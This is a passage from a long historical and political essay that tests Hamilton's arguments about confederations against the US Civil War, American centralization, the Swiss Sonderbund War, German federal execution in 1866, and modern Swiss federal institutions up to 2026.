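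South Carolina's convention met again and withdrew its nullification of the tariffs. It also nullified the Force Bill, which was no longer needed. Both sides claimed victory. The threat of enforcement mattered, but South Carolina's isolation probably mattered as much. No other southern state endorsed nullification, and South Carolina itself had a large party of armed Unionists. The state also got most of what it wanted on tariffs, so other members could have concluded that threatening the union worked.

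### Slavery, secession and the limits of the model

Whether the Philadelphian system was stable depends partly on who counts as a member of it. Nearly four million people were slaves in 1860. They had no vote and no right to bear arms, and the law gave their owners almost complete control over them. The restraints that kept the states from dominating one another also kept the free states from interfering with slavery. Deudney notes the many American aggressions against Indian nations as the country expanded. The American order was a negarchy among white citizens and their governments that imposed a harsh hierarchy on the people it excluded.

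Pairing free and slave states also depended on a steady supply of suitable land. In 1848 there were fifteen of each. California joined as a free state in 1850, followed by Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859, which left the slave states with 30 senators against 36. Deudney observes that after Minnesota and Oregon joined, the South looked unable to recover its position without new territory in the Caribbean. The need to maintain the balance therefore encouraged the South to seek conquests abroad.

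South Carolina seceded in December 1860, after Abraham Lincoln had won the presidency on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories. Ten more states followed. Hamilton had argued that federal law would reach citizens through courts and magistrates, but South Carolina's federal judge resigned the day after the election, and other federal officers there did the same. Lincoln had a regular army of about 16,000. When he called for 75,000 militiamen in April 1861, the governors of Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas refused, and their states left the union. Control of arms was spread among the states, which had protected them from a despotic president but now allowed eleven of them to fight a war in which more than 600,000 soldiers died.

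Mittal and colleagues trace the Civil War to two incompatible visions of what the union was and what it was worth, and do not regard it as a constitutional failure in itself. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of stability. They hold that a constitution must let its people find new bargains when circumstances change, that the bargain must be credible, and that everyone able to wreck the system must judge himself better off with it than without it. By 1860 the South had the means to leave and no promise about the future of slavery that it trusted. The constitution failed that test, though probably no division of arms and votes could have made slavery acceptable to both sides for ever.

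The period is still the main evidence for people who want to apply the model to relations between countries. *Reviving the Libertarian Interstate Federalist Tradition* (2021) proposes bringing countries around the world under the United States Constitution one by one. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, argue that the system could not be applied successfully between countries.

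Deudney's own account partly supports such doubts, since he allows that the system owed something to its time and place. An ocean separated the states from the great powers. They had inherited English law, language and political habits, and settlers could satisfy their hunger for land by moving west. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's later book *Bounding Power*, finds it unclear how existing states could form a global union without the violence and hierarchy that it is supposed to prevent. Others doubt that mutual restraint would be enough even if such a union formed. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, compares Deudney's proposal with a rival school that thinks only an authoritative world state could remove the danger of nuclear war.

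### How power moved to the centre

Wars often enlarge the governments that fight them, and a chapter in the Mercatus Center's *Interstate Federalism* discusses this as one of the issues a federation of nations would have to address. The Civil War enlarged the federal government, which introduced an income tax, a national paper currency and national banks. In 1863 it began to conscript soldiers directly, without waiting for governors to supply them. After the war, the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that no state could leave the union unilaterally.

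The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbade states to deny anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws, and gave Congress power to enforce this. It partly served the purpose of Madison's proposed veto on state laws, because people could now ask federal courts to protect them from their own state. For most of the next century, though, the courts let southern states segregate black citizens and keep them from voting. When the federal government finally acted, it used the states' own soldiers, as in 1963, when President Kennedy took control of Alabama's National Guard, the modern form of its militia, to enforce school desegregation.

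Two amendments of 1913 removed other limits. The Sixteenth let Congress tax incomes without dividing the burden among the states by population, which gave the federal government revenue that grows with the economy. The Seventeenth had voters instead of state legislatures elect senators. Deudney argues that the Senate had already weakened as an assembly of states, because national parties had formed and legislatures had failed to make senators follow their instructions, so this amendment changed less than it appears to.

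Spending shifted to the federal government more slowly. Between 1790 and 1860, according to Mittal and colleagues, state and local governments spent over $450 million on transport improvements, while the federal government spent $60 million. The states dominated taxation and economic regulation until the middle of the twentieth century. Federal spending was roughly 3 per cent of GDP in 1930, 15 per cent in 1950, 21 per cent in 1980 and 23 per cent in 2024. The Depression, the Second World War, the Cold War and programmes such as Social Security and Medicare account for most of the rise.

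Much of this money passes through the states with conditions attached. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money to make them extend the programme to more people. That money was often more than a tenth of a state's budget, so the threat left the states no real choice. These grants reverse the old system of requisitions, because the centre now collects the money from citizens and the states have to meet its terms to get some of it back.

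Bednar, in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, suggests why voters do not always stop the centre from growing. Madison had expected the public to punish encroachment, but Bednar's voters judge only results, and re-elect a politician whose results pass some threshold. In her example, a government scores 7 on its own task and 4 on another government's task, and the threshold is 8. Suppose, for illustration, that luck can move the first score by half a point either way and the second by five points. If the government keeps to its own task, it can never pass 8. If it encroaches, its score falls between −1 and 9, so it has a one-in-ten chance of passing. It will therefore encroach, although voters get a worse service on average. With a threshold of 6, it would keep to its own task, where it is sure to pass. Bednar concludes that elections deter encroachment under ordinary conditions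 but can encourage it under extreme ones, and that this may justify a role for judges.

### The rule against commandeering

The one firm protection the Supreme Court has given states is that Congress may not order them to pass laws or order their officials to carry out federal programmes. Congress may still regulate people directly and offer states money on conditions. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Court struck down a requirement that states take ownership of radioactive waste produced within their borders, reasoning that voters might blame state politicians for a policy that Congress had written. *Printz v. United States* (1997) freed county sheriffs from a duty to run background checks on people buying handguns.

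The anti-commandeering rule forbids the federal government to give orders to state governments, as Congress had done under the Articles of Confederation. This limits federal power in practice. If a state declines to help with immigration arrests or drug raids, federal agencies must rely on their own officers, and they have far fewer than the states and cities do. State judges are an exception, because the supremacy clause obliges them to apply federal law.

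Critics object that the text of the Constitution contains no such rule. Bellia and Clark (2020), in *The International Law Origins of American Federalism*, try to find a textual basis for it by drawing on founding-era international law. Schwartz (2023), in *The International Law Origins of Compact Theory*, replies that the framers consistently rejected an international-law view of the union. He thinks Bellia and Clark's argument would work better as an account of the origins of compact theory, on which Calhoun based nullification.

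### Troops and grants in 2025 and 2026

Relations between Washington and many states worsened sharply after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. *Agonistic Federalism*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes how conflict accelerated suddenly in his first six months back in office, which many people had not expected at all.

The sharpest disputes concerned the National Guard, which governors normally command. A federal statute lets the president take it over if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. In June 2025 Trump used the statute to send Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration arrests, over the governor's objection. A district judge ruled against him, but an appeals court let him keep control of the troops while the case continued. It held that judges could review his decision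 but had to give it great deference.

In October Trump took control of 300 members of the Illinois Guard for use around Chicago, again against the governor's wishes. A district judge blocked the deployment, and on 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to lift the block, with three justices dissenting. The Court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military, which would let the president call up the Guard under this provision only where the military could lawfully execute the laws. The government had not shown that the military could do so in Illinois. The order was provisional and did not affect other statutes, including the Insurrection Act, which gives presidents wider powers. A week later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

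The administration also tried to use grants to get states to help with immigration enforcement, which the commandeering rule prevents it from ordering them to do. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation told states that they must cooperate with immigration authorities to keep receiving its money. Twenty states sued, and in June a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the condition, finding that Congress had probably not authorized it and that it had little to do with roads. In September another judge in the same court ruled against similar conditions on disaster and security grants. These rulings limit what a department can demand on its own, but Congress could still write such a condition into law if it was clear, was related to the grant's purpose and did not put so much money at risk that states had no real choice.

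## Force against disobedient members: Switzerland in 1847 and Germany in 1866

In 1815, after the wars against Napoleon, the German states and the Swiss cantons formed new confederations of the kind Hamilton had condemned. The German founding act was signed on 8 June and the Swiss one on 7 August. Each confederation had an assembly of delegates, who voted as their governments instructed, and an army made up of members' contingents. Each assembly later voted to use some members' troops against others. Switzerland became a federation after its war of 1847, while the German Confederation dissolved about ten weeks after its vote of June 1866.

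### The Swiss treaty

The Federal Treaty (*Bundes-Vertrag zwischen den XXII. Cantonen der Schweiz*) joined 22 sovereign cantons, which guaranteed one another's territory and constitutions. Their envoys met once a year in an assembly called the Diet, where each canton had one vote. Each canton owed two soldiers for every hundred inhabitants, 32,886 men in all, and a fixed share of 540,107 francs for war and other common costs.

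Clause 6 forbade the cantons to form alliances that harmed the Confederation or the rights of other cantons. Clause 12 guaranteed the monasteries and their property. Clause 8 required three-quarters of the votes for war, peace and foreign alliances. An absolute majority of twelve cantons could settle other federal business, including measures for internal security, so the Diet needed fewer votes to use force against a canton than to go to war with a foreign state.

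The treaty sent some disputes between cantons to arbitrators and forbade the parties to arm in the meantime. It excluded disputes over matters the treaty guaranteed, and it set out no procedure for punishing a canton that broke the treaty.

### The Sonderbund

From 1830 liberals took power in many of the larger cantons and pressed for a stronger national government. Their attempt to revise the treaty failed in 1832–33 because any change needed the consent of every canton. The quarrel then became religious. According to the Swiss government's history *On the way to becoming a federal state (1815-1848)*, Aargau closed its monasteries in 1841 in breach of the treaty. The Diet let the matter drop two years later, after Aargau had reopened four nunneries. In 1844 Lucerne invited the Jesuits to run its secondary schools, which it had a legal right to do. Bands of armed radicals marched on Lucerne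 that year and again in 1845 to overthrow its government, but they lost, and more than a hundred people died.

In 1845 seven Catholic, conservative cantons (Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden, Zug, Fribourg and Valais) formed an alliance for their protection, which became known as the Sonderbund, or separate alliance. Liberals held that it violated clause 6, and the alliance's appeals to Austria and France for support strengthened the liberals' case. The seven cantons could answer that armed bands had already attacked one of them, and that Aargau had broken clause 12 without punishment. Hamilton had warned that whoever held the majority would judge a member's excuses for defaulting, and in Switzerland the majority also chose which breach to punish.

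According to Bouquet's *Guerre du Sonderbund*, the liberals lacked the twelve votes they needed in the Diet until Geneva and St Gallen changed sides. In July 1847 the Diet ordered the Sonderbund to dissolve. Bouquet counts twelve and a half votes for the order, since some cantons had split into halves with half a vote each. The majority was narrow, but its twelve full cantons owed 74 per cent of the federal army under the treaty's scale of contributions. The Sonderbund owed 17 per cent of the men and under 12 per cent of the money.

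### Twenty-five days in November

The Diet gave the command to Guillaume-Henri Dufour, an engineer from Geneva who opposed a powerful federal government. The Sonderbund chose Johann Ulrich von Salis-Soglio, a Protestant whose home canton, Graubünden, sent troops to the other side. After the seven cantons walked out of the Diet, the remaining members ordered Dufour on 4 November to carry out the July decision.

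Dufour described his plan in a campaign report that Leuthy printed in *Récit des derniers événements survenus en Suisse* (1848). The Diet had first allotted him 50,000 men to keep order, and the cantons' reserves nearly doubled that. He meant to use large forces from the start, so that his opponents would lose hope of resisting and fewer men would die. When troops from Uri seized the St Gotthard pass, he left it to them and kept preparing to attack Fribourg, which had no land link to its allies. He brought up 60 heavy guns and sent the Fribourg government a demand for surrender that revealed his strength. It surrendered on 14 November.

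Zug gave up a week later without a fight. On 23 November federal troops broke through at Gisikon, outside Lucerne, where Dufour counted 19 of his men killed and 76 wounded. Lucerne fell the next day, and Valais, the last to hold out, surrendered on 29 November. Swiss Spectator's *The Sonderbund War that brought Peace* puts the total at 93 dead and 510 wounded in 25 days, fewer deaths than in the raids on Lucerne.

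The same article gives the Sonderbund 80,000 men against 100,000, a ratio that overstates its fighting strength. The seven cantons had only about 415,000 inhabitants, so 80,000 soldiers would have been almost a fifth of the population. Many of them must have belonged to the Landsturm, the home guard of last resort, whose bands repeatedly scattered when Dufour's columns approached.

Hamilton had expected obedient members to refuse to march against disobedient ones. In Switzerland in 1847, only Neuchâtel, whose prince was the king of Prussia, and the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused. The Diet later made them pay 300,000 and 15,000 francs respectively towards a fund for war widows and orphans.

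### Why no foreign army came

Hamilton had also expected foreign powers to help the rebels. At the Congress of Vienna, the great powers had guaranteed Switzerland's neutrality and borders, and the conservative ones thought this gave them a say in its constitution. Austria sent the Sonderbund money and munitions but took weeks to agree with France on anything more. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, sympathized with the liberals and would not join an intervention.

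The war was nearly over by the time the powers acted. Lucerne fell on 24 November, and Maissen (2018) dates their diplomatic note to the Diet to the end of that month. The powers later warned the victors against changing the constitution, but in February and March 1848 revolutions broke out in France, Austria and Prussia, and their governments could no longer attend to Switzerland. Dufour's speed kept foreign armies out during the war, but the liberals were free to rewrite the treaty afterwards largely because of luck.

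### From treaty to constitution

The Diet finished a new constitution in the spring of 1848 and put it to the cantons. Fifteen and a half accepted it and six and a half rejected it. Swiss Spectator's *12 September 1848 and the Swiss Constitution* counts 54,320 votes against it out of 199,904 valid votes, or 27 per cent.

These figures overstate consent. Five of the seven Sonderbund cantons voted no, as did Ticino, which had fought on the federal side. The other two Sonderbund cantons, Lucerne and Fribourg, accepted the constitution under liberal governments that had come to power after the defeat. Lucerne counted everyone who stayed at home as a yes, and in Fribourg the cantonal parliament decided without asking the voters. Without those two, the constitution would still have had the support of 13½ of the 22 cantons, far short of the unanimity the old treaty required. The Swiss government's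 history calls the majority decision "a revolutionary act". The American framers had likewise broken the amendment rule of the Articles of Confederation, but they had not first defeated the states that disagreed.

The Swiss Federal Archives' *The Swiss state and its citizens after 1848* records that the victors treated the constitution as binding on all cantons and that the defeated cantons at first tried to resist it. They did not take up arms again. According to Swissvotes, every former Sonderbund canton except Fribourg voted no in an 1866 vote on freedom of belief, so the old division persisted in how cantons voted.

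### Federal execution in Germany

The *Deutsche Bundesakte* joined Germany's sovereign princes and free cities in a permanent union for the security of Germany and the balance of power in Europe. Like the Swiss treaty, it let members make alliances, except against the union or one another. Austria chaired the Federal Assembly in Frankfurt. A narrow council of 17 votes handled the Assembly's ordinary business, with one vote for each of the eleven largest members and six shared among the rest.

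The union's army consisted of ten corps. Austria supplied three, Prussia three and Bavaria one, and the smaller states jointly supplied the other three. The original quotas, set at one man for every hundred inhabitants, came to about 300,000 men. Austria owed 31 per cent of them and Prussia 26 per cent. No Swiss canton owed a comparable share of its union's troops, as Bern, the largest, owed 14 per cent.

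Germany had what the Swiss treaty lacked, a written procedure for using force against a member. It was called federal execution, and rules of 1820 set out its steps:

- The Assembly found that a government had failed in its duties and gave it a deadline to comply.
- If the deadline passed, the Assembly asked one or more uninvolved members to supply troops, and appointed commissioners to direct them.
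- The troops could occupy the state, while the commissioners could take over its government and suspend laws that conflicted with federal law.
- The disobedient government paid the costs.

Federal execution was always directed at a government rather than its subjects, so it fitted Hamilton's description of a union that could enforce its law only by arms. The *Schlussakte der Wiener Ministerkonferenz* (1820) let the narrow council take ordinary decisions by absolute majority but allowed only the full Assembly to declare war. As in Switzerland, it was therefore easier to send troops against a member than against a foreign state.

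The Assembly ordered executions against small members such as Brunswick and Frankfurt in the 1830s. The largest came in 1863. Denmark's king was also duke of Holstein and Lauenburg, and therefore a member of the Confederation. His government was trying to bind the neighbouring duchy of Schleswig to Denmark, which the German governments saw as a breach of Denmark's earlier promises. In December the Assembly voted eight to seven for execution, and about 12,000 Saxon and Hanoverian soldiers entered Holstein. The Danes withdrew without fighting.

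The procedure had worked against a member that had to supply little more than 1 per cent of the federal army, but it could not control Austria and Prussia, which had to supply most of it. They wanted to occupy Schleswig as well, and when the Assembly rejected their plan, they invaded on their own in February 1864. Denmark ceded the duchies to them that October, and Prussia then pressed Saxony and Hanover to withdraw their troops.

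### The vote of 14 June 1866

Austria and Prussia agreed in 1865 that Austria would administer Holstein and Prussia would administer Schleswig. They soon fell out, and the underlying issue was which of them would lead Germany. In April 1866 Prussia signed a secret alliance with Italy against Austria, although the founding act banned alliances against fellow members. On 1 June Austria asked the Assembly to decide the future of the duchies. Prussia declared that this broke their agreement and marched into Holstein.

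Austria then moved that the Assembly mobilize the non-Prussian parts of the federal army. It relied on a rule that let the Assembly stop members from taking the law into their own hands, and it skipped the slower steps of a federal execution, although historians often call the measure by that name. The motion passed on 14 June with nine of the 17 votes. Accounts put the opposition at five or six, depending on whether they include Prussia, which refused to take part in the vote.

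Prussia's envoy replied that the vote had broken the federal treaty and that his government no longer considered itself bound by it. The next day Prussia told Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel to disarm and accept its plan for a new union, and gave them only hours to answer. When they refused, it invaded all three.

The nine votes represented about 60 per cent of the federal contingents, and on paper the rest of the Confederation outnumbered Prussia almost three to one. Much of that force never fought together. Several northern states sided with Prussia. Anhalt, one of the smallest, protested that the mobilization was meant for a war against Prussia. Members on Austria's side also had to raise money from their own parliaments, and on the eve of the vote the Karlsruher Zeitung reported that the lower house of Hesse-Darmstadt had split 27 to 21 over mobilization funds. Hanover's army surrendered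 before the end of June. Bavaria and its neighbours fielded about twice as many men as the Prussian force sent against them but still lost, because their commanders failed to combine their armies.

Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz in Bohemia on 3 July, with more than 200,000 men on each side. Austria accepted the end of the Confederation in the August peace treaty, and the Assembly last met on 24 August. APuZ's *Entscheidungsjahr 1866* (1966) compares what happened to three states that had backed Austria's motion. Prussia annexed Hanover, brought Saxony into a new Prussian-led North German Confederation, and made a military alliance with Bavaria. The southern states joined the new confederation in 1870–71, when it became the German Empire.

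### Was Hamilton right?

The outcomes followed the strength of the disobedient members, as Hamilton predicted. Holstein, with about 1 per cent of the federal contingents, gave way without fighting. The Sonderbund, with 17 per cent, lost a short war. Prussia, with 26 per cent, destroyed the union that had voted against it. The law did not decide the winner in Germany, where the side with a majority in the Assembly lost.

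The gap between the Sonderbund's 17 per cent of the federal troop quotas and Prussia's 26 per cent is too small to explain such different results. The quotas measured what members owed, not what they could raise. Prussia's quota was about 79,000 men, but it brought well over twice that many to Königgrätz alone. It also had provinces outside the Confederation, and a single government commanded its whole army, while the Sonderbund was a scattered group of seven cantons. In 1866 Prussia had about 19 million people, the Austrian Empire about 35 million and Austria's German allies about 14 million, so population alone favoured Austria. A union that relies on its members' troops needs to know how strong each member really is, and neither confederation limited the forces its members could keep.

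Foreign powers probably mattered more than Hamilton's argument allows. Italy helped Prussia in 1866 by tying down a large Austrian army south of the Alps. In a similar crisis in 1850, Austria and Bavaria sent troops into Hesse-Kassel in the Confederation's name, against Prussian objections. Both sides mobilized, but Russia supported Austria, and Prussia backed down. So a confederation could make a strong member retreat when that member was isolated, though Austria and Russia supplied most of the pressure. The disobedient Swiss cantons also ended up isolated in 1847.

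Dufour's generalship explains the low death toll of 1847 better than it explains the victory, because he had far more trained men and could have won a slower war if foreign armies had stayed away. In Germany, generalship may have decided the outcome. The battle of Königgrätz was still undecided when a second Prussian army arrived on the Austrian flank. If Austria had won, the Confederation might have survived with a weakened Prussia inside it, which would have been strong evidence against Hamilton's argument. But the Confederation would also have had one member strong enough to dominate the rest, so it might have moved towards central rule.

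Lenient terms help to explain why the Swiss peace lasted. Dufour ordered his men to protect churches and spare the defeated, and federal troops had left by February 1848. The Sonderbund governments did have to resign, and their cantons had to pay for the war, but the new federation forgave the unpaid part of the debt in 1852. The defeated cantons kept their territory and got the same two seats in the new upper house as the other full cantons, whereas Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866.

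Hamilton thought the first war against a member would probably end the union. In Switzerland the union survived, but the victors replaced its treaty within ten months and stopped relying on the cantons to carry out every federal decision.

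## Switzerland since 1848

Switzerland is still officially called the Swiss Confederation, but it has been a federation since 1848. The federal government has its own taxes, court and army, and its laws bind individuals directly. Under Article 3 of the constitution, the cantons are sovereign except where the constitution limits them, and they keep every right that it does not give to the federal government. The Swiss Federal Archives note that only a constitutional amendment can extend the federal government's powers.

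The liberals who wrote the 1848 constitution had just won the Sonderbund War and could have tried to give the central government much more power. Roca, in *The Confederation's policy of concordance*, argues that they instead met several of the losers' demands. The cantons kept control of schools and churches, and they gained a chamber of parliament and a say in every later amendment. Roca directs an institute for direct democracy and clearly admires the Swiss system, but the concessions were real. He also acknowledges that the victors banned the Jesuits.

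### Two chambers and two majorities

The National Council has 200 seats, divided among the cantons by population. The Council of States has two seats for each full canton and one for each half-canton. The chambers have equal powers, so the large cantons cannot pass a law that most of the small cantons' members oppose. Members of both chambers vote as they choose, whereas envoys to the old Diet followed their governments' instructions.

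Under Article 142 of the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), an amendment needs a double majority, meaning a majority of those voting nationwide and a majority of the cantons. The popular vote within a canton decides the canton's vote, so its government cannot cast that vote against the wishes of its own voters. Six cantons have half a vote each, so the 26 cantons have 23 votes and an amendment needs twelve. No single canton can block an amendment the way Rhode Island and later New York blocked the American import duty.

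This rule has allowed frequent change. The Swiss amended their 1874 constitution 140 times before they replaced it in 1999, while the United States has amended its constitution 27 times since 1789. The rule also gives small cantons real influence, because the smallest cantons that together hold the 11½ votes needed to block an amendment contain less than a fifth of the population. In 2013 about 54 per cent of voters approved an article that would have given the federal government a larger part in family policy, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

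### How a power moves to the centre

The recent vote on fireworks shows that even a minor matter can go through the full procedure for a popular initiative. Campaigners wanted a national ban on noisy fireworks, which cantons and communes had been free to restrict or allow. They drafted a constitutional amendment, collected the 100,000 signatures required within 18 months, and filed the initiative in November 2023. The federal government advised voters to reject it, partly because local authorities could already act.

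On 29 November 2026, 59.76 per cent of voters and all 26 cantons approved a constitutional amendment on the sale and use of noisy fireworks, according to provisional figures in Libnanews' *Schweiz*. Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026) describes the result as expected. The amendment allows exceptions for events of more than regional importance. Parliament must still write a law setting out the details, and opponents can collect signatures to force another vote on that law.

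### Voters and the seven-member executive

Since 1874 citizens have been able to challenge ordinary federal laws too. If 50,000 voters or eight cantons request a referendum within 100 days of a law's publication, the law needs a simple majority of votes nationwide (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). The popular initiative, introduced in 1891, lets citizens propose constitutional amendments that parliament does not want.

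The referendum matters more in Switzerland than it would in the United States because Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even when they think them unconstitutional. Voters therefore do part of the job that Americans leave to the Supreme Court. Bednar's model of American elections showed how voters who judge a government on its whole record can end up rewarding encroachment. A referendum avoids some of this problem because voters judge a single law, so good results elsewhere cannot hide an encroachment. But voters need not consider whether the law respects the division of powers, and they may well approve an encroachment if they like what the law does.

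Parliament elects the executive, the Federal Council, for four-year terms. Its seven members decide together, and the presidency rotates each year and gives its holder no power over the others, which makes it hard for one leader to take over the central government. The winners of the 1847 civil war held all seven seats until 1891, when parliament elected the first Catholic conservative, after Catholics had used the referendum to defeat a series of federal laws. Since 1959 the largest parties have divided the seats roughly by strength. A party that can defeat laws by referendum is less of a threat inside the government, because the others can bargain with it before a bill is finished.

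### Cantons as the centre's officials

Cantonal officials carry out most federal law. They assess and collect the federal income tax, and the cantons keep a share of the proceeds. This keeps the federal bureaucracy small and lets cantons adapt the rules to local conditions.

Cantonal collection of the federal tax resembles the arrangement Hamilton condemned, in which the centre depends on member governments to act. But federal law already binds the taxpayer and fixes the rates, so cantonal legislatures do not decide each year whether to raise the money. A taxpayer who disputes the bill can take the case up to a federal court.

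Courts have also made cantons obey. Switzerland gave women the vote in federal elections in 1971, but the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept refusing them a vote in cantonal affairs, the last time in April 1990. That November the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the cantonal constitution already entitled women to vote, and women voted there the following spring. No troops were needed, but the canton had only about 14,000 people, so its obedience is weak evidence of what a strong canton would do.

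### Taxes that expire

Parliament's power to levy the income tax and value added tax (VAT), which together bring in well over half of federal revenue, expires at the end of 2035 unless voters and cantons renew it. They last did so in March 2018, when about 84 per cent of voters and every canton agreed.

The income tax began in 1941 as a defence tax, according to a speaker for the National Council's security committee quoted in cash's *Mehr Geld für Rüstung*. Expiry dates keep an emergency tax from becoming permanent by default, because the federal government has to ask for the money again. In practice, few voters would let both taxes lapse to punish a modest encroachment, since that would wreck the federal budget. The renewal vote is more useful as a deadline for the parties to agree on terms.

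The limits on rates matter more from year to year, because they are in the constitution and raising them takes a double majority. On the same day as the fireworks vote, the government asked to raise the standard VAT rate from 8.1 to 8.5 per cent to fund an extra monthly pension payment each year. Moneycab's *Mehrwertsteuererhöhung für die AHV gemäss Hochrechnung abgelehnt* describes the increase as a constitutional amendment, and cash's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird Volk und Ständen abgelehnt* reports that 55.2 per cent of voters and 24 of the 26 cantons rejected it.

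Voters and cantons had approved the extra pension in March 2024, and pensioners were still due to receive it first in December 2026, at a cost of nearly 4.3 billion francs. The pension fund will now shrink faster. A constitution that lets voters approve a benefit in one vote and refuse the tax in another restrains the centre, but it can also leave the centre without new money to pay for what voters approved.

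The next day the National Council began debating how to pay for more weapons. The government wanted another VAT increase, but the security committee's majority argued that Sunday's vote had shown how hard it would be to win approval for one. Among other savings, it proposed taking 400 million francs a year from the cantons' share of the federal income tax. The cantons currently get 21.2 per cent, but the constitution guarantees them only 17, so Parliament can reduce their share to that level by ordinary law, subject to a referendum.

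### Equalization between cantons

Low-tax cantons attract rich people and companies, so the gaps between cantons would grow if nothing offset them. Bluewin's *Ein Kanton zahlt viermal mehr als alle anderen* (2026) reports that the federal government and the cantons will redistribute 6.9 billion francs in 2027, a record and 527 million more than in 2026. About 5.7 billion of this evens out differences in how much tax cantons can raise. The federal government pays 60 per cent of that part and the richer cantons 40 per cent. Another 915 million compensates cantons for burdens such as mountainous terrain and big cities, and 273 million goes to temporary measures.

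Under the 2027 fiscal equalization among the cantons, Zug will pay a net 529 million francs, or 4,001 per inhabitant. Bern will receive the largest total, about 1.71 billion francs. Valais will receive 2,449 francs per inhabitant and Jura 2,405. SRF's *Finanzausgleich 2027* lists Bern, Valais and Aargau as the main beneficiaries.

The contributions from rich cantons are requisitions, like those of the American Congress. In 2004 voters approved the system by a wide margin, and only Zug, Schwyz and Nidwalden voted against it. Those three cantons will pay the most per head in 2027, and although they complain about the sums, they pay them. Requisitions can evidently work where a published formula sets the amount, the federal government contributes more than the cantons do, and a canton that refused to pay would face a federal court and a government that also sends it money.

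### Jura and Moutier

The Congress of Vienna gave German-speaking, Protestant Bern a stretch of the Jura hills where most people spoke French. The northern districts were Catholic and the southern ones mostly Protestant. A separatist movement gained support in 1947, after Bern's parliament refused to put a French-speaking minister in charge of public works. In the 1960s some militants turned to arson and bombings.

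In 1970 Bern's citizens changed the cantonal constitution so that the Jura districts could decide their own future. In June 1974 the region voted for a new canton by about 52 to 48 per cent. The southern districts, which had voted no, voted again in March 1975 and chose to stay with Bern, and communes along the new border could choose their side later that year. Creating a canton also required changing the federal constitution, so the whole country voted in September 1978. More than four-fifths of voters and every canton approved, and the canton of Jura came into being on 1 January 1979.

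Moutier, a town of about 7,000 people on the Bernese side, remained divided over whether to join Jura. It voted narrowly to do so in 2017, but the authorities annulled the result because of irregularities. In a second vote in March 2021, about 55 per cent chose Jura. The two cantons negotiated a treaty, their voters approved it in September 2024, and the town changed canton on 1 January 2026. Because the number of cantons stayed the same, the transfer needed the federal parliament's approval but not a national vote.

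The procedure was slow and did not prevent all violence, but it let one of the most powerful cantons give up land without a war. It kept breaking the question into smaller ones until most people had a border they could accept. The 1815 treaty had included no agreed way to do this.

### Why the federation lasted

Any of several conditions may explain the federation's survival better than its constitution does. Switzerland is small and neutral, and for most of its history it had dangerous neighbours. Its language and religious divisions also cut across each other. French-speakers lived in Protestant cantons such as Geneva and Vaud and in Catholic ones such as Fribourg, and German-speakers were divided in the same way, so opponents on one question could be allies on another.

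Most of the conditions that might explain peace among the Swiss cantons after 1848 already existed in 1847. The country was even smaller then, with fewer than two and a half million people, and the Diet had first declared it neutral in 1674. Religious and linguistic divisions also cut across each other, yet the cantons fought. None of these conditions can by itself explain why war among the cantons stopped, though the federal institutions might not have worked without them. Because Switzerland was small and neutral throughout, its experience alone cannot show what would happen in a large or belligerent country.

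Outside threat varied more, so the Swiss record is better evidence of its effect. The threat from neighbouring monarchies did not unite the cantons before 1848, and the founders wrote the constitution while revolutions abroad were reducing that threat. The union has also survived since 1989, though no neighbour has threatened it in that time. Threat may have helped to hold it together in between, particularly during the two world wars, but it was neither enough to prevent the civil war nor necessary for the federation to last.

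Neutrality may also have limited centralization by sparing Switzerland the kind of wars that moved power to the centre in the United States. It did not prevent centralization entirely, since the Swiss federal income tax dates from a war that the country stayed out of. In the First World War many German-speakers sympathized with Germany and many French-speakers with France, and joining either side could have split the country.

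The Jura dispute is the best evidence that it matters whether linguistic and religious divisions cut across each other. French-speaking Catholics, who differed from most Bernese in both language and religion, left to form a new canton, while French-speaking Protestants in the southern districts, who differed only in language, mostly stayed. The German-speaking Catholics of the Laufen valley are a partial exception. They differed only in religion but left for Basel-Landschaft in 1994, though by then the new canton had cut them off from the rest of Bern.

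The constitution and the victors' terms were the largest changes between the war and the peace, which is a good reason to give them some of the credit. Swiss Spectator's *The Constitution of 1848* points to the railways, a common currency and the end of tolls between cantons, all of which gave people more to lose from another war. Roca, following the historian Oskar Vasella, gives more weight to an older habit of seeking agreement. That is hard to test, and the habit had not kept the cantons from fighting in 1847. Power-sharing between parties in the executive cannot explain the first 43 years of peace, because the liberals governed alone during that time.

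### The double majority and the European Union

Swiss politicians are now divided over whether the cantons get a vote on new agreements with the European Union. Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* describes a package that both sides signed on 2 March 2026. It updates agreements on free movement and transport and adds others on electricity, health and food safety. Switzerland would adopt changes in EU law in the sectors the package covers. A joint tribunal would settle disputes, but it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice whenever it needed EU law interpreted. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions.

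The Swiss government proposed putting its package of treaties with the EU to an optional referendum, which needs only a majority of voters. Kleinschmidt's (2026) *Ständerat tritt nach langer Debatte klar auf EU-Vertragspaket ein* reports that the Council of States agreed in September to take up the package. Two days later, the council voted 23 to 17, with three abstentions, to require a majority of both voters and cantons. According to cash's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*, it backed two ways of doing this, a special referendum without a constitutional amendment and an amendment anchoring the package in the constitution.

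Supporters of requiring a double majority argued that the package of agreements with the EU changes the legal order so deeply that the cantons should have a say, and that its rights of free movement conflict with the constitution's article on controlling immigration. Opponents replied that the agreements need no constitutional amendment and that earlier packages with the EU had needed only a simple majority. Daniel Jositsch, a member for Zurich, called the double majority a boyish trick to sink the agreements.

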